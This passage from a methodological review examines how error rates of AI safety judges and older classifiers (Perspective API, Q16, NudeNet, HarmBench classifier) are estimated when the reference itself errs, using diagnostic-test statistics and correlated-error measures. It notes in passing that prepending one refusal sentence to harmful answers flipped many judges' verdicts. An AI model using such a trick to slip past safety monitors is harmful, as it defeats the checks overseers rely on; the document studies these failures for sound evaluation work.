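In the typhoid example with unrelated mistakes, this gives (0.24 − 0.16) / 0.10 = 80%, the correct sensitivity. With correlated mistakes, it gives (0.24 − 0.144) / 0.10 = 96%, and the correction hasn't removed any of the bias. The matching formula for specificity gives 94%, but the true figure is 90%, so the corrected estimates overstate the test's performance on both measures.

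Substituting the covariances into the formula shows how large the problem can be:

corrected sensitivity = S + [u + v(1 − p)/p] / (s + t − 1).

At a prevalence of 10%, the factor (1 − p)/p is 9, so covariance among harmless items counts nine times as much as the same covariance among harmful items. For the judge and classifier in the first example, u and v of 0.01 would raise the corrected sensitivity from 80% to about 97%. A v of 0.01 means that both instruments wrongly flag 15 of every 1,000 harmless items instead of 5, an overlap so small that few researchers could rule it out.

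*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) used simulations to compare Staquet's formulas with Brenner's. When the new test's mistakes were unrelated to the reference's, Staquet's formulas were accurate whether the new test was better or worse than the reference, but Brenner's were not. Even Staquet's could produce impossible results, such as a sensitivity above 100%, when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%. Both methods failed when the mistakes were related, unless the covariances were close to zero.

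The choice of correction formula can change a study's conclusion. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed a test for precancerous lesions in 261 patients with HIV. Its uncorrected sensitivity was 65%. Brenner's formula lowered it to 50%, while Staquet's raised it to 89%.

The result also depends on what researchers assume about the reference. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, estimated how accurately specialists read recordings of brain activity without information about the patient. The reference was a set of readings made with that information. The specialists' estimated specificity was 64% assuming a perfect reference, and 81% assuming the reference caught 90% of abnormal recordings and correctly cleared 98% of normal ones. This calculation also assumes that mistakes in the two sets of readings are unrelated.

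The condition still applies when people are the reference. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that knowing human error rates makes it possible to recover a judge's error rates, but only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to people's mistakes among items with the same correct label.

### Estimating accuracy without a trusted reference

Some methods aim to estimate the accuracy of both instruments when neither is known. Hui and Walter published the best-known one in 1980. It applies two tests to two populations with different prevalences. If the tests' mistakes are unrelated, there are six unknowns to estimate, which are two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. A table of the two tests' results in each population provides three independent numbers, so the two populations together provide as many numbers as there are unknowns.

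For a judge and Q16, the populations could be images from ordinary prompts and images from prompts designed to produce violence. Harmful and harmless images are distributed differently across the four cells of the table, and each population's table mixes the two distributions according to its share of harmful images. Comparing the tables shows how the mix changes as harmful images become more common. The assumption of unrelated mistakes then determines the two distributions, which give the sensitivities and specificities. The equations also have a second solution with "harmful" and "harmless" swapped, so the user has to assume that the instruments do better than chance.

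*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions behind the method. The populations must differ in prevalence, each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, and the tests' results must be independent among animals with the same true disease status.

The first assumption is easy to satisfy by choosing suitable prompts. The second is doubtful, because prompts that produce more violence may also produce more obvious violence, which both instruments would detect more often. For judges that assess AI agents, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that error rates can depend on the records a judge reads and do not generally carry over from one agent to another.

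The correction formulas also relied on the third assumption, and they failed when it was false. The typhoid figures with correlated mistakes show what happens here when it is false. In this example, the new test is the judge, blood culture is the classifier, and a second population has a prevalence of 60%. Solving the Hui-Walter equations gives these results.

| | True value | Hui-Walter estimate |
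|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 96% |
| Judge's specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Classifier's sensitivity | 50% | 61% |
| Classifier's specificity | 100% | 100% |
| Prevalence, first population | 20% | 16% |
| Prevalence, second population | 60% | 49% |

The method treats many of the harmful items that both instruments miss as harmless, so harm looks rarer and the instruments look better than they are. We can't detect this error from the data, because the wrong estimates reproduce all eight cells exactly. Adding more populations wouldn't help, because their tables would be mixtures of the same two patterns and would add no information about the patterns themselves.

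Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, tested the method on machine classifiers whose true accuracy they could check. They trained each pair of classifiers on different columns of the data to make their mistakes less related. On breast cancer data, most of the estimated error rates were close to the true ones, but the estimated prevalences were 82% and 4%, while the true values were 64% and 12%.

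On census data, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, the method estimated prevalence accurately but underestimated the error rates. It put the false positive rates at 0.8% and 1.0%, when the true rates were 5.8% and 9.4%, and its estimates of both false negative rates were also too low. Slote and Lee used women and men as the two populations, so differences in error rates between the sexes may have contributed to these underestimates. Error rates are harder to estimate for a judge and an image classifier than for these pairs, since both work from the same pixels.

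Hui and Walter's method is a simple latent class model, which treats the true label as an unobserved category and estimates the error rates that best explain the observed labels. The counting rule in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* requires only one population for three tests with unrelated mistakes, so a team could add a second judge to the first judge and Q16. But another language model may not add much independent information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

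Asking the same judge repeatedly is even less useful. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, with each model rating every item ten times. On the balanced half of the test, a model's ten ratings carried as much information as one or two independent ones. A latent class model that assumed the ratings were independent underestimated the judges' total error in all 42 settings tested. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value calculated from human labels.

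Latent class models can account for shared mistakes if there are enough labels to estimate them. Zhang and Martinez added one parameter for the correlation between ratings, and their intervals then contained the human-label value about 90% of the time on the balanced data. This parameter corrects for a judge repeating its own mistakes, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that the judge makes consistently on the same kind of item and that a second instrument might share.

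Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five medical tests, four of them similar to one another. Models that wrongly assumed the tests were independent gave biased estimates. Models that allowed for dependence among both infected and uninfected people lost little precision even when the tests were independent, so the team recommends allowing for dependence by default. That advice is impossible to follow with only one judge and one classifier, because the two covariances raise the number of unknowns in the Hui-Walter design to eight, but the tables still supply only six numbers.

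Researchers therefore have to use what they know about the instruments to judge which ones are likely to share mistakes. Keddie and colleagues give two common reasons for dependence: severe cases are easier for every test to detect, and some tests use the same mechanism. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, which studies a disease of sheep and goats, allows for shared mistakes between two antibody tests because both measure the same biological process, but treats them as independent of tests that detect the bacterium itself.

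Both reasons probably apply to a judge and an older classifier. Both can flag a graphic image of a wound more easily than an implied threat, and both may have learned from similar captioned images on the web. Nothing in a latent class model ensures that the category behind their agreement is harm, either. If both reacted mainly to blood-red colours, the model would estimate how well they detect those colours, and the researcher would label that category "harmful". The FDA notes that different latent class models can fit the same data equally well but give very different accuracy estimates, and it recommends reporting results under a range of models and assumptions.

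## How often the older classifiers are right

Calculating the limits on a judge's error rate requires knowing how often the older classifier is wrong on similar items. A few studies have measured this by having people label the same items. The results vary so much with the kind of item, the definition of harm and the threshold that none of these classifiers has a single accuracy figure that later papers can reuse.

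### Perspective API against human annotators

Perspective did very well in one small test. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) used it to score texts that vision-language models had written about pictures of people. To check the scores, three of the paper's authors labelled 50 texts as non-toxic or potentially toxic, seeing only the text. They drew the texts in equal numbers from five ranges of Perspective's score. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures chance-corrected agreement among more than two labellers, was 0.88. They then added Perspective as a fourth labeller, with a score of 0.3 as the threshold for toxicity, and kappa was still 0.88.

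The team repeated the exercise with 50 texts that mentioned the race of a person who appeared to be Black. The three people agreed about as well as before, with a kappa of 0.86, but adding Perspective lowered it to 0.72. This drop understates how much Perspective disagreed with the people, because only three of the six pairs of labellers include Perspective. If chance agreement was about the same with and without Perspective, its average kappa with a person was roughly 0.58 (2 × 0.72 − 0.86), compared with roughly 0.88 on the first set. Some of the disagreements were over texts that mentioned both race and a weapon, which Perspective flagged and the people did not. One of these texts described a Black policewoman with a gun in her holster.

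The figure of 0.88 is also probably somewhat too high, because the team found that a threshold of 0.3 worked well on the same 50 texts it used to measure agreement. Other researchers commonly use 0.5 or 0.7.

Perspective does much worse when researchers use it to measure something other than toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, cites a test on tweets by members of the US Congress that people had labelled for political incivility. Perspective's F1 score was at most 0.33 at any threshold. Safety benchmarks often use Perspective to measure things at least as far from toxicity, since an answer can give dangerous instructions in polite language.

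Even the meaning of "toxic" is uncertain. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, annotators could apply the label if a comment met either criterion alone. Many toxicity benchmarks take their labels from the same annotation scheme, so Perspective's success on them shows mainly that it learned the scheme. Perspective also had an undocumented limit of scoring only the first 501 characters of a text, so anything harmful later in a chatbot's answer would not affect the score.

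Perspective's mistakes also fall unevenly across groups. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that it disproportionately flagged African-American English and slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed, but missed indirect expressions of hatred. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97. Outsiders can measure these disparities but cannot trace their causes, because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were.

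A judge that handled dialect better than Perspective would disagree with it on these texts, and a validation study that used Perspective as the reference would count each disagreement as the judge's error. This doesn't mean Perspective was unusually bad. Hartmann and colleagues report that it outperformed academic hate speech models in real-world tests, and point out that its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

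### A reference that changed and is about to close

Perspective's accuracy also depended on the date, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers to cite. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of this retraining on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its makers had scored the sentences by September 2020 and split each one into a prompt and a continuation.

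When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, the number above the 0.5 toxicity threshold had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% reduction, although these counts give 46%. Only 232 prompts had changed from non-toxic to toxic, so about 10,300 must have changed in the other direction.

The two versions agreed on about 89% of the prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.63. The texts were identical, so under any fixed definition of toxicity, at least one version was wrong wherever they disagreed, and their error rates must add up to more than 10%.

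The sample probably exaggerates the change. The dataset's makers had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the old version's scale, and sentences with very high scores are rare on the web. The top quarter therefore probably included many that the old version had scored too high, and a retrained version would tend to lower those scores. After the second scoring, only 5,228 sentences were still in the top quarter. Part of the drop may well have been an improvement, but a judge validated against the 2020 scores would have scored higher by repeating the old version's mistakes.

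The changes also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models, scored each model's outputs when it added the model, so its table mixed results from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which changed the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd least toxic, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The ranks of the least toxic models barely changed.

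Nobody will be able to repeat such a test once Perspective shuts down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues argue that scores will then be impossible to recover or verify, which makes benchmarks based on Perspective irreproducible. Of the papers they reviewed, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models.

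Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can still compare new judges with Perspective. Researchers will need to obtain the texts elsewhere, if they can, because the archive holds only scores and record identifiers. It also cannot restore the version of Perspective that an older paper used, and it has no scores for the outputs of future models. The team recommends the archive only as a fixed point for historical comparisons, and human labels as the reference for new work where possible.

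Perspective's closure is a bigger obstacle to repeating past results than to checking whether they were right. If researchers kept their texts, people can still label them and find out how often Perspective was wrong. If a paper gives only an agreement figure, readers can't check either the judge or Perspective.

### Q16 and NudeNet on human-labelled images

For images, the broadest test is UnsafeBench. Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords to search for potentially unsafe images in LAION-5B, a collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. Two of the authors labelled every image, and a third labelled the ones they disagreed on. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, only moderate agreement. Without the images that were too blurry or unclear to classify, the set contains 10,146 images, 40% of them unsafe.

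The team tested older classifiers and several vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4V from 2023. The table gives F1 scores for seven of the eleven categories. The older classifier is NudeNet for sexual images and Q16 for everything else.

| Category | Older classifier, real images | GPT-4V, real images | Older classifier, generated images | GPT-4V, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
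| Sexual | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Violence | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Shocking | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Self-harm | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Illegal activity | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Deception | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Hate | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

GPT-4V scored higher than the older classifier in every category here except hate. Both often scored lower on generated images, but F1 also depends on the share of unsafe images, which differed between the two sources. The comparison between GPT-4V and the older classifier is more reliable because both labelled the same images.

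These results weaken the case for using Q16 to validate GPT-4o, as Na and colleagues did for generated images of violence. On such images in UnsafeBench, Q16 scored 0.61 and GPT-4V, GPT-4o's predecessor, scored 0.71. If Q16 was also less accurate than GPT-4o on Na and colleagues' images, many of the disagreements would have been Q16's mistakes.

Qu and colleagues calculated an F1 score of 0.665 for the common combination of Q16 and NudeNet across the categories it covers. GPT-4V scored 0.709 across all eleven categories, based on a majority vote over three prompts. It scored 0.61 with the simplest prompt alone, which asked it to classify the image as safe or unsafe, and 0.71 with a prompt that defined unsafe content and told it to set aside its own definition. Whether the judge or the older pair looks more accurate can therefore depend on the judge's prompt.

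The results for hate also show why a single score is not enough. Q16 caught 69% of the hateful images and correctly cleared 83% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4V caught 86% but cleared only 58%. Q16 separated the two groups somewhat better, with a Youden's J of 0.53 compared with 0.43 for GPT-4V, but a team that mainly wanted to avoid missing hateful images might still prefer GPT-4V. Both classified the same 58 hateful images as safe, including some with neo-Nazi symbols, and comparing their labels with each other would not have revealed those misses.

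### Images from current generators

Image generators have changed a great deal since Qu and colleagues collected their images. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on images from recent commercial systems. Team members labelled about 1,300 images, counting as harmful only those they considered explicit violations. The judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed criteria.

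The table shows each instrument's results for nudity. The first figure is its sensitivity. The second is the number of images it would flag for every 100 that people considered explicit, calculated by dividing its sensitivity by its precision and rounding to the nearest ten. An instrument that flagged as many images as people considered explicit would score 100.

| Generator | NudeNet | Q16 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
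|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 12%, 20 | 81%, 510 | 73%, 140 |
| DALL·E 3 | 8%, 10 | 57%, 210 | 70%, 100 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 24%, 30 | 19%, 20 | 71%, 100 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5%, 30 | 9%, 40 | 91%, 160 |

NudeNet missed at least three quarters of the explicit images from every generator. Q16's accuracy varied more between generators. If Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2 had produced explicit images at the same rate, Q16 would have flagged about twenty times as many from Nano Banana Pro as from GPT-Image-2. A paper that ranked the two by Q16's flag rate would have mostly measured how Q16's accuracy differed between them.

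These figures shouldn't be applied to ordinary pictures. The images came from attempts to make the systems break their own rules, and commercial systems block much of the obvious nudity before anyone receives it, so what gets through is probably harder than average to detect. Under the strict definition, any flag on a borderline image also counts as a false alarm, and Q16 was not designed specifically to detect nudity.

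The comparison also favours Gemini. The team revised Gemini's criteria after inspecting mistakes in trial runs and chose its threshold using human labels, while the older classifiers used thresholds from earlier papers. Some of Gemini's lead may come from this tuning. But the results still show that NudeNet is a poor reference for a judge of such images, because a judge that caught most of the nudity would often disagree with it.

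Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, ran a smaller check covering sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. Two people labelled a random sample of 400 generated images, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker matched the final labels on 59.0% of the images, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5%, and the Moderation API service on 89.2%. A later paper might treat any of these automatic tools as an established reference, yet their error rates here ranged from 11% to 41%.

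Leng and colleagues used Moderation API for their main results and repeated the analysis with Unsafe Diffusion. They concluded that both sets of results supported their finding that image generators built on language models produce more unsafe images than diffusion models. The averages mostly agree, but not for every model. On one set of long prompts, Moderation API gave Janus, a language-model-based generator, a higher rate of unsafe images than both diffusion models, while Unsafe Diffusion gave it a lower rate than both.

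### One detector, several thresholds

A paper that reports agreement with NudeNet also has to report the settings it used. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) uses a confidence threshold of 0.6 and cites earlier work for it. Xue and colleagues also use 0.6. Kil and colleagues use 0.8 in their EBSG paper because they consider the false-positive rate too high at lower thresholds. A detection with a confidence of 0.7 therefore counts in the first two papers but not in the third.

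The papers also count different things. Konovalova and colleagues report that their method reduced NudeNet detections from 612 to 105, and a single image can contain several detections, while Kil and colleagues report the share of images flagged. Q16's settings also vary, since Kil and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.7 instead of its original rule.

Raising a threshold can only remove flags. This reduces false alarms, such as the swimwear pictures that worried Kil and colleagues, but it may increase the misses that Kharlapenko and colleagues found. The best setting depends on the images and on which mistake matters more, so researchers need human labels to choose it. Kil and colleagues used their human labels to test their judge, not to set NudeNet's threshold.

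The freedom to choose NudeNet's threshold makes agreement figures easier to inflate. A judge's agreement with NudeNet can rise or fall when the threshold changes, even though the judge's verdicts stay the same. A team that tried several thresholds and reported the best result would overstate how well the two normally agree.

### The HarmBench classifier on model answers

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier and three small open judges with human labels on 596 language model answers. The answers came from the set that HarmBench's makers had used to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao took the majority label as correct.

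The published rates imply that people judged 270 of the answers harmful and 326 harmless, so the number of mistakes of each kind can be calculated.

| Instrument | Precision | Sensitivity | Answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 315 | 7 | 52 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 216 | 95 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 50 | 223 | 3 |
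| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 18 | 254 | 2 |

The true attack success rate on this set is 45%. The estimate would be 53% with the HarmBench classifier, 36% with Phi, 8% with the larger Qwen model and 3% with the smaller one. The larger Qwen model had high precision (almost everything it flagged was harmful), but its estimate would be far too low because it missed five out of six harmful answers.

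Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the precision of the classifier or judge that produced it. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 44%, which is close to the true rate because the classifier missed few harmful answers. For the larger Qwen model, it gives 8%, which is too low because multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the model missed.

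The older classifier was clearly the best of the four, but this result is weak evidence about today's strongest judges. The study included no frontier model: the three judges have at most about seven billion parameters, and Gao ran them in a compressed 4-bit form. Gao didn't tune their prompts, and acknowledges that the wording may explain part of the low sensitivity. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage, because its makers had assembled these answers to validate it.

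The HarmBench classifier's mistakes would still matter if researchers used it to check a better judge. It was wrong on 59 of the 596 answers, so a perfect judge would agree with it on only 90%. In 52 of the 59 disagreements, the classifier would flag the answer as harmful and the judge would not. A paper that treated the classifier's labels as correct would report that the perfect judge had missed 52 of 315 harmful answers, or about one in six.

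Like the perfect judge, the larger Qwen model would mostly disagree with the classifier by not flagging answers that the classifier flagged. There were at least 265 such answers. Only 52 of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so at least 213 of those 265 answers were harmful. Most of these disagreements would therefore be Qwen's errors, whereas any disagreement with the perfect judge would be the classifier's error.

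Knowing the classifier's error rate on the same answers only helps identify very bad judges. Qwen disagreed with the classifier on at least 44% of the answers, so it must have been wrong on at least 34%. A judge that disagreed on only 59 answers could have an error rate anywhere from 0% to 20%, and someone would have to read those answers to narrow the range.

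## Errors that the judge and the classifier share

Such a judge's error rate, between 0% and 20%, depends on how many of the classifier's mistakes it repeats. Researchers can't get that number from the agreement figure, but they can measure it if they have human labels. The way the judge and the classifier were built also often suggests whether they will share mistakes.

### Measuring shared errors

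To measure shared errors, researchers mark every item 1 if an instrument got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. The resulting string of ones and zeros is the instrument's error vector, and the phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two such vectors. If the instruments have error rates e₁ and e₂ and are both wrong on a share b of items, then

phi = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

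Suppose a judge is wrong on 100 of 1,000 outputs and a classifier on 150.

| | Outputs both get wrong | Phi | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 15 | 0 | 78% |
| Some shared mistakes | 60 | 0.42 | 87% |
| Judge's mistakes all shared | 100 | 0.79 | 95% |

Phi can't reach 1 here because the classifier always makes at least 50 mistakes that the judge doesn't. Phi combines the covariances from the agreement formula with any tendency of both instruments to be less accurate on harmful items than on harmless ones, or the reverse.

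Phi between verdicts can be calculated without correct labels, unlike phi between error vectors, but it measures how closely judges agree, not whether they make the same errors. Two perfect judges would have a verdict phi of 1 and no errors at all. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks spread over several messages, reports verdict phi for several safety judges and finds that every pair was positively but only moderately correlated. This is a good reason not to rely on one judge, but it is little evidence about shared errors.

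*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing measure called error consistency. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, (A − C) / (1 − C), but C is the agreement that two independent instruments would reach given their accuracies. In the middle row of the table, C is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, so error consistency is (0.87 − 0.78) / 0.22 = 0.41.

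Unlike kappa, error consistency does not rise merely because both instruments are usually right. Suppose each instrument correctly labels 90% of harmful items and 90% of harmless ones, in a sample with equal numbers of both. If their mistakes are unrelated, their kappa is 0.64 and their error consistency is zero.

Goel and colleagues extend the measure to multiple-choice questions and call the result CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The chance term is

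C = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)m,

where q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). Two models that choose different wrong answers therefore count as disagreeing. For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency, so a check of a safety judge can use the simpler formula.

For a panel of k judges, the mean phi across all pairs gives an effective number of votes:

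effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi).

Averaging k uncorrelated errors divides their variance by k, but correlation reduces that benefit. If the mean correlation between errors is phi, k judges are worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × phi) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured a mean phi of 0.391 among nine models from seven developers, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same mean phi could never bring the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. A judge and a classifier with that phi would together be worth 1.44 votes.

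The nine models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, 100 people had labeled the relationship, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. If the models had made errors independently at the same rates, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. With independent errors, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

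### Labels from the same models

A classifier can learn a judge's mistakes directly if its training labels come from that judge or a closely related model. The HarmBench classifier learned from such labels. According to *HarmBench*, the team first adjusted GPT-4's prompts until its verdicts matched human labels well. GPT-4 then labelled a set of answers. The team added every answer on which their classifier disagreed with GPT-4 to a pool of training examples, and retrained the classifier on the whole pool. After 15 rounds, the classifier agreed more with GPT-4 and was also more accurate on the human-labelled answers.

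The classifier evidently learned much that was correct, but its training also treated GPT-4's mistakes as correct answers and concentrated on the items where the two had disagreed. If a paper validates a GPT-4 judge against this classifier, some of the agreement is what the training was meant to produce. Later OpenAI models may share some of GPT-4's tendencies, so the same concern applies to them, though less strongly.

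It can be hard to find out where a classifier's labels came from. *PAM* (2025) reports that GPT-4 produced the labels for WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier with 86,000 training examples, and that people audited them. *GLiGuard* (2026), which trains a new classifier on the same data, describes the labels as human-annotated. *PAM*'s account is more specific, and a reader who relied on *GLiGuard*'s would think these classifiers were more independent of language models than they probably are. *GLiGuard* also used GPT-4.1 to assign the categories of harm.

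One model's labels can influence another dataset indirectly. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, used the majority vote of three language models to label chatbot answers. The models and prompts were chosen because their labels correlated best with WildGuard's. If GPT-4 labelled WildGuard's training data, those labels influenced the choice of this panel even though GPT-4 was not a member. The labellers for *X-Guard* (2025), a multilingual classifier, included general Llama and Qwen models, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 2. A classifier trained on these labels could share mistakes with both safety judges and older classifiers.

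This concern is smaller for Q16 and Perspective because they learned from human ratings. But a judge whose training data included comments labelled under Jigsaw's scheme could still pick up the same annotators' habits, such as treating African-American English as toxic.

### A common base model

Many safety classifiers are general language models with extra training. *ExpGuard* (2026) traces Llama Guard 3 to Llama 3.1 8B and WildGuard to Mistral 7B, and *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) traces Llama Guard 4 to Llama 4 Scout. A researcher who prompts a Llama model as a judge and checks it against Llama Guard may therefore be comparing two versions of the same model. If the original model learned little about some slang or language, both versions could miss threats written in it.

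Models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or a base model, but models from different developers make similar mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on one set of exam questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

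On the larger set, sharing a developer was associated with an increase of 6.6 percentage points in how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, and sharing a base architecture with an increase of 7.6 points. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the team accounted for these links. In one case that was hard to explain, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though the team knew of no public connection between them.

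*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found an even smaller effect of family. Phi was only 0.047 higher between models from the same developer than between models from different ones. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest phi was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Lower correlation may also help less than expected. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to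 8.9%.

Rearranging the formula for phi shows why:

b = e₁e₂ + phi × √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

The number of shared mistakes depends on the two error rates as well as on phi. In the middle row of the earlier table, the judge and the classifier were both wrong on 60 of 1,000 outputs. Halving phi would reduce this to about 38, and halving the classifier's error rate instead would reduce it to about 41. A team choosing a reference should therefore not accept a much less accurate one just because it comes from a different company.

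### The same definition of harm

The judge and the classifier can also share a definition of harm that leaves something out. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) scores attacks with the HarmBench classifier and a GPT-4.1-mini judge, and takes both prompts from HarmBench. The classifier's prompt excludes vague or very short answers. If a chatbot gives the one missing step of a dangerous procedure in a single line, two instruments following that rule could both leave the answer unflagged. Both would have applied the rule correctly, but under a broader definition of harm both would be wrong. GPT-4o and Q16 were similarly linked in Na and colleagues' test, where GPT-4o, the judge, answered the question that Q16 is named after.

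Models can apply the same unwritten standard. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested seven open models as judges of whether chatbots' replies were psychologically safe. Three could not reliably produce a score in the required format. Another three, two Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4, could, but they gave almost every reply 4 or 5 out of 5 and caught only 2%, 0% and 0% of the safety failures. Any two of these three would agree on nearly every failure because both would miss it.

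*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the cultural values expressed by generated images, also involves a shared standard. The team showed three vision-language models and three people 60 pairs of images and asked which image in each pair expressed a given value more strongly, or whether the two were about the same.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
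|---|---|---|
| One judge with another | 74% | 0.55 |
| One person with another | 54% | 0.30 |
| Majority of judges with majority of people | 38% | 0.15 |

Someone who compared the judges only with each other would have thought they were more reliable than the people. The judges and the people disagreed mostly about whether two images differed. The human majority called 30 of the 60 pairs about the same, while the judges' majority did so for only 5. In the 30 pairs where the human majority chose an image, the judges' majority chose the same one 22 times.

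Sixty pairs is a small sample, and people who agree only moderately with each other are an unreliable reference. The judges also did much better on the simpler question of whether an image expressed a value at all, where the team's main automatic method reached a kappa of 0.65 with the human majority. A safety judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts does a task more like this one. Judges that rate how severe a harm is, or choose the worse of two outputs, seem more exposed to the problem that Lyu and colleagues found.

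### The same surface cues

Judges may react to something that usually accompanies harm instead of to the harm itself. *WAtcher* (2026), a paper on robot safety, tested whether ten general models could tell if a robot's planned movements were dangerous. In some questions, the robot was cutting near a person's hand, and the dangerous and safe versions differed only in where the hand was. Eight models caught every dangerous version, but seven of those eight also flagged at least 86% of the safe ones. They seem to have reacted mainly to a knife and a hand appearing together.

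In text, a refusal can also do the opposite and make a harmful answer look safe. Gao added one sentence of refusal to the start of harmful answers that each instrument had correctly flagged. The three prompted judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed only 0.4%. Other purpose-built classifiers may be more prone to this error. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, warns that they can misjudge answers that combine a refusal with unsafe help. If the reference classifier in a validation study had this weakness, it would agree with a judge that made the same error.

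### Items that are hard for everyone

Even two unrelated instruments would share some mistakes if certain items were hard for both, such as a blurred photograph or a threat phrased as a joke. This is the least worrying explanation for a positive phi, but it doesn't seem to explain much of the overlap in language models' errors.

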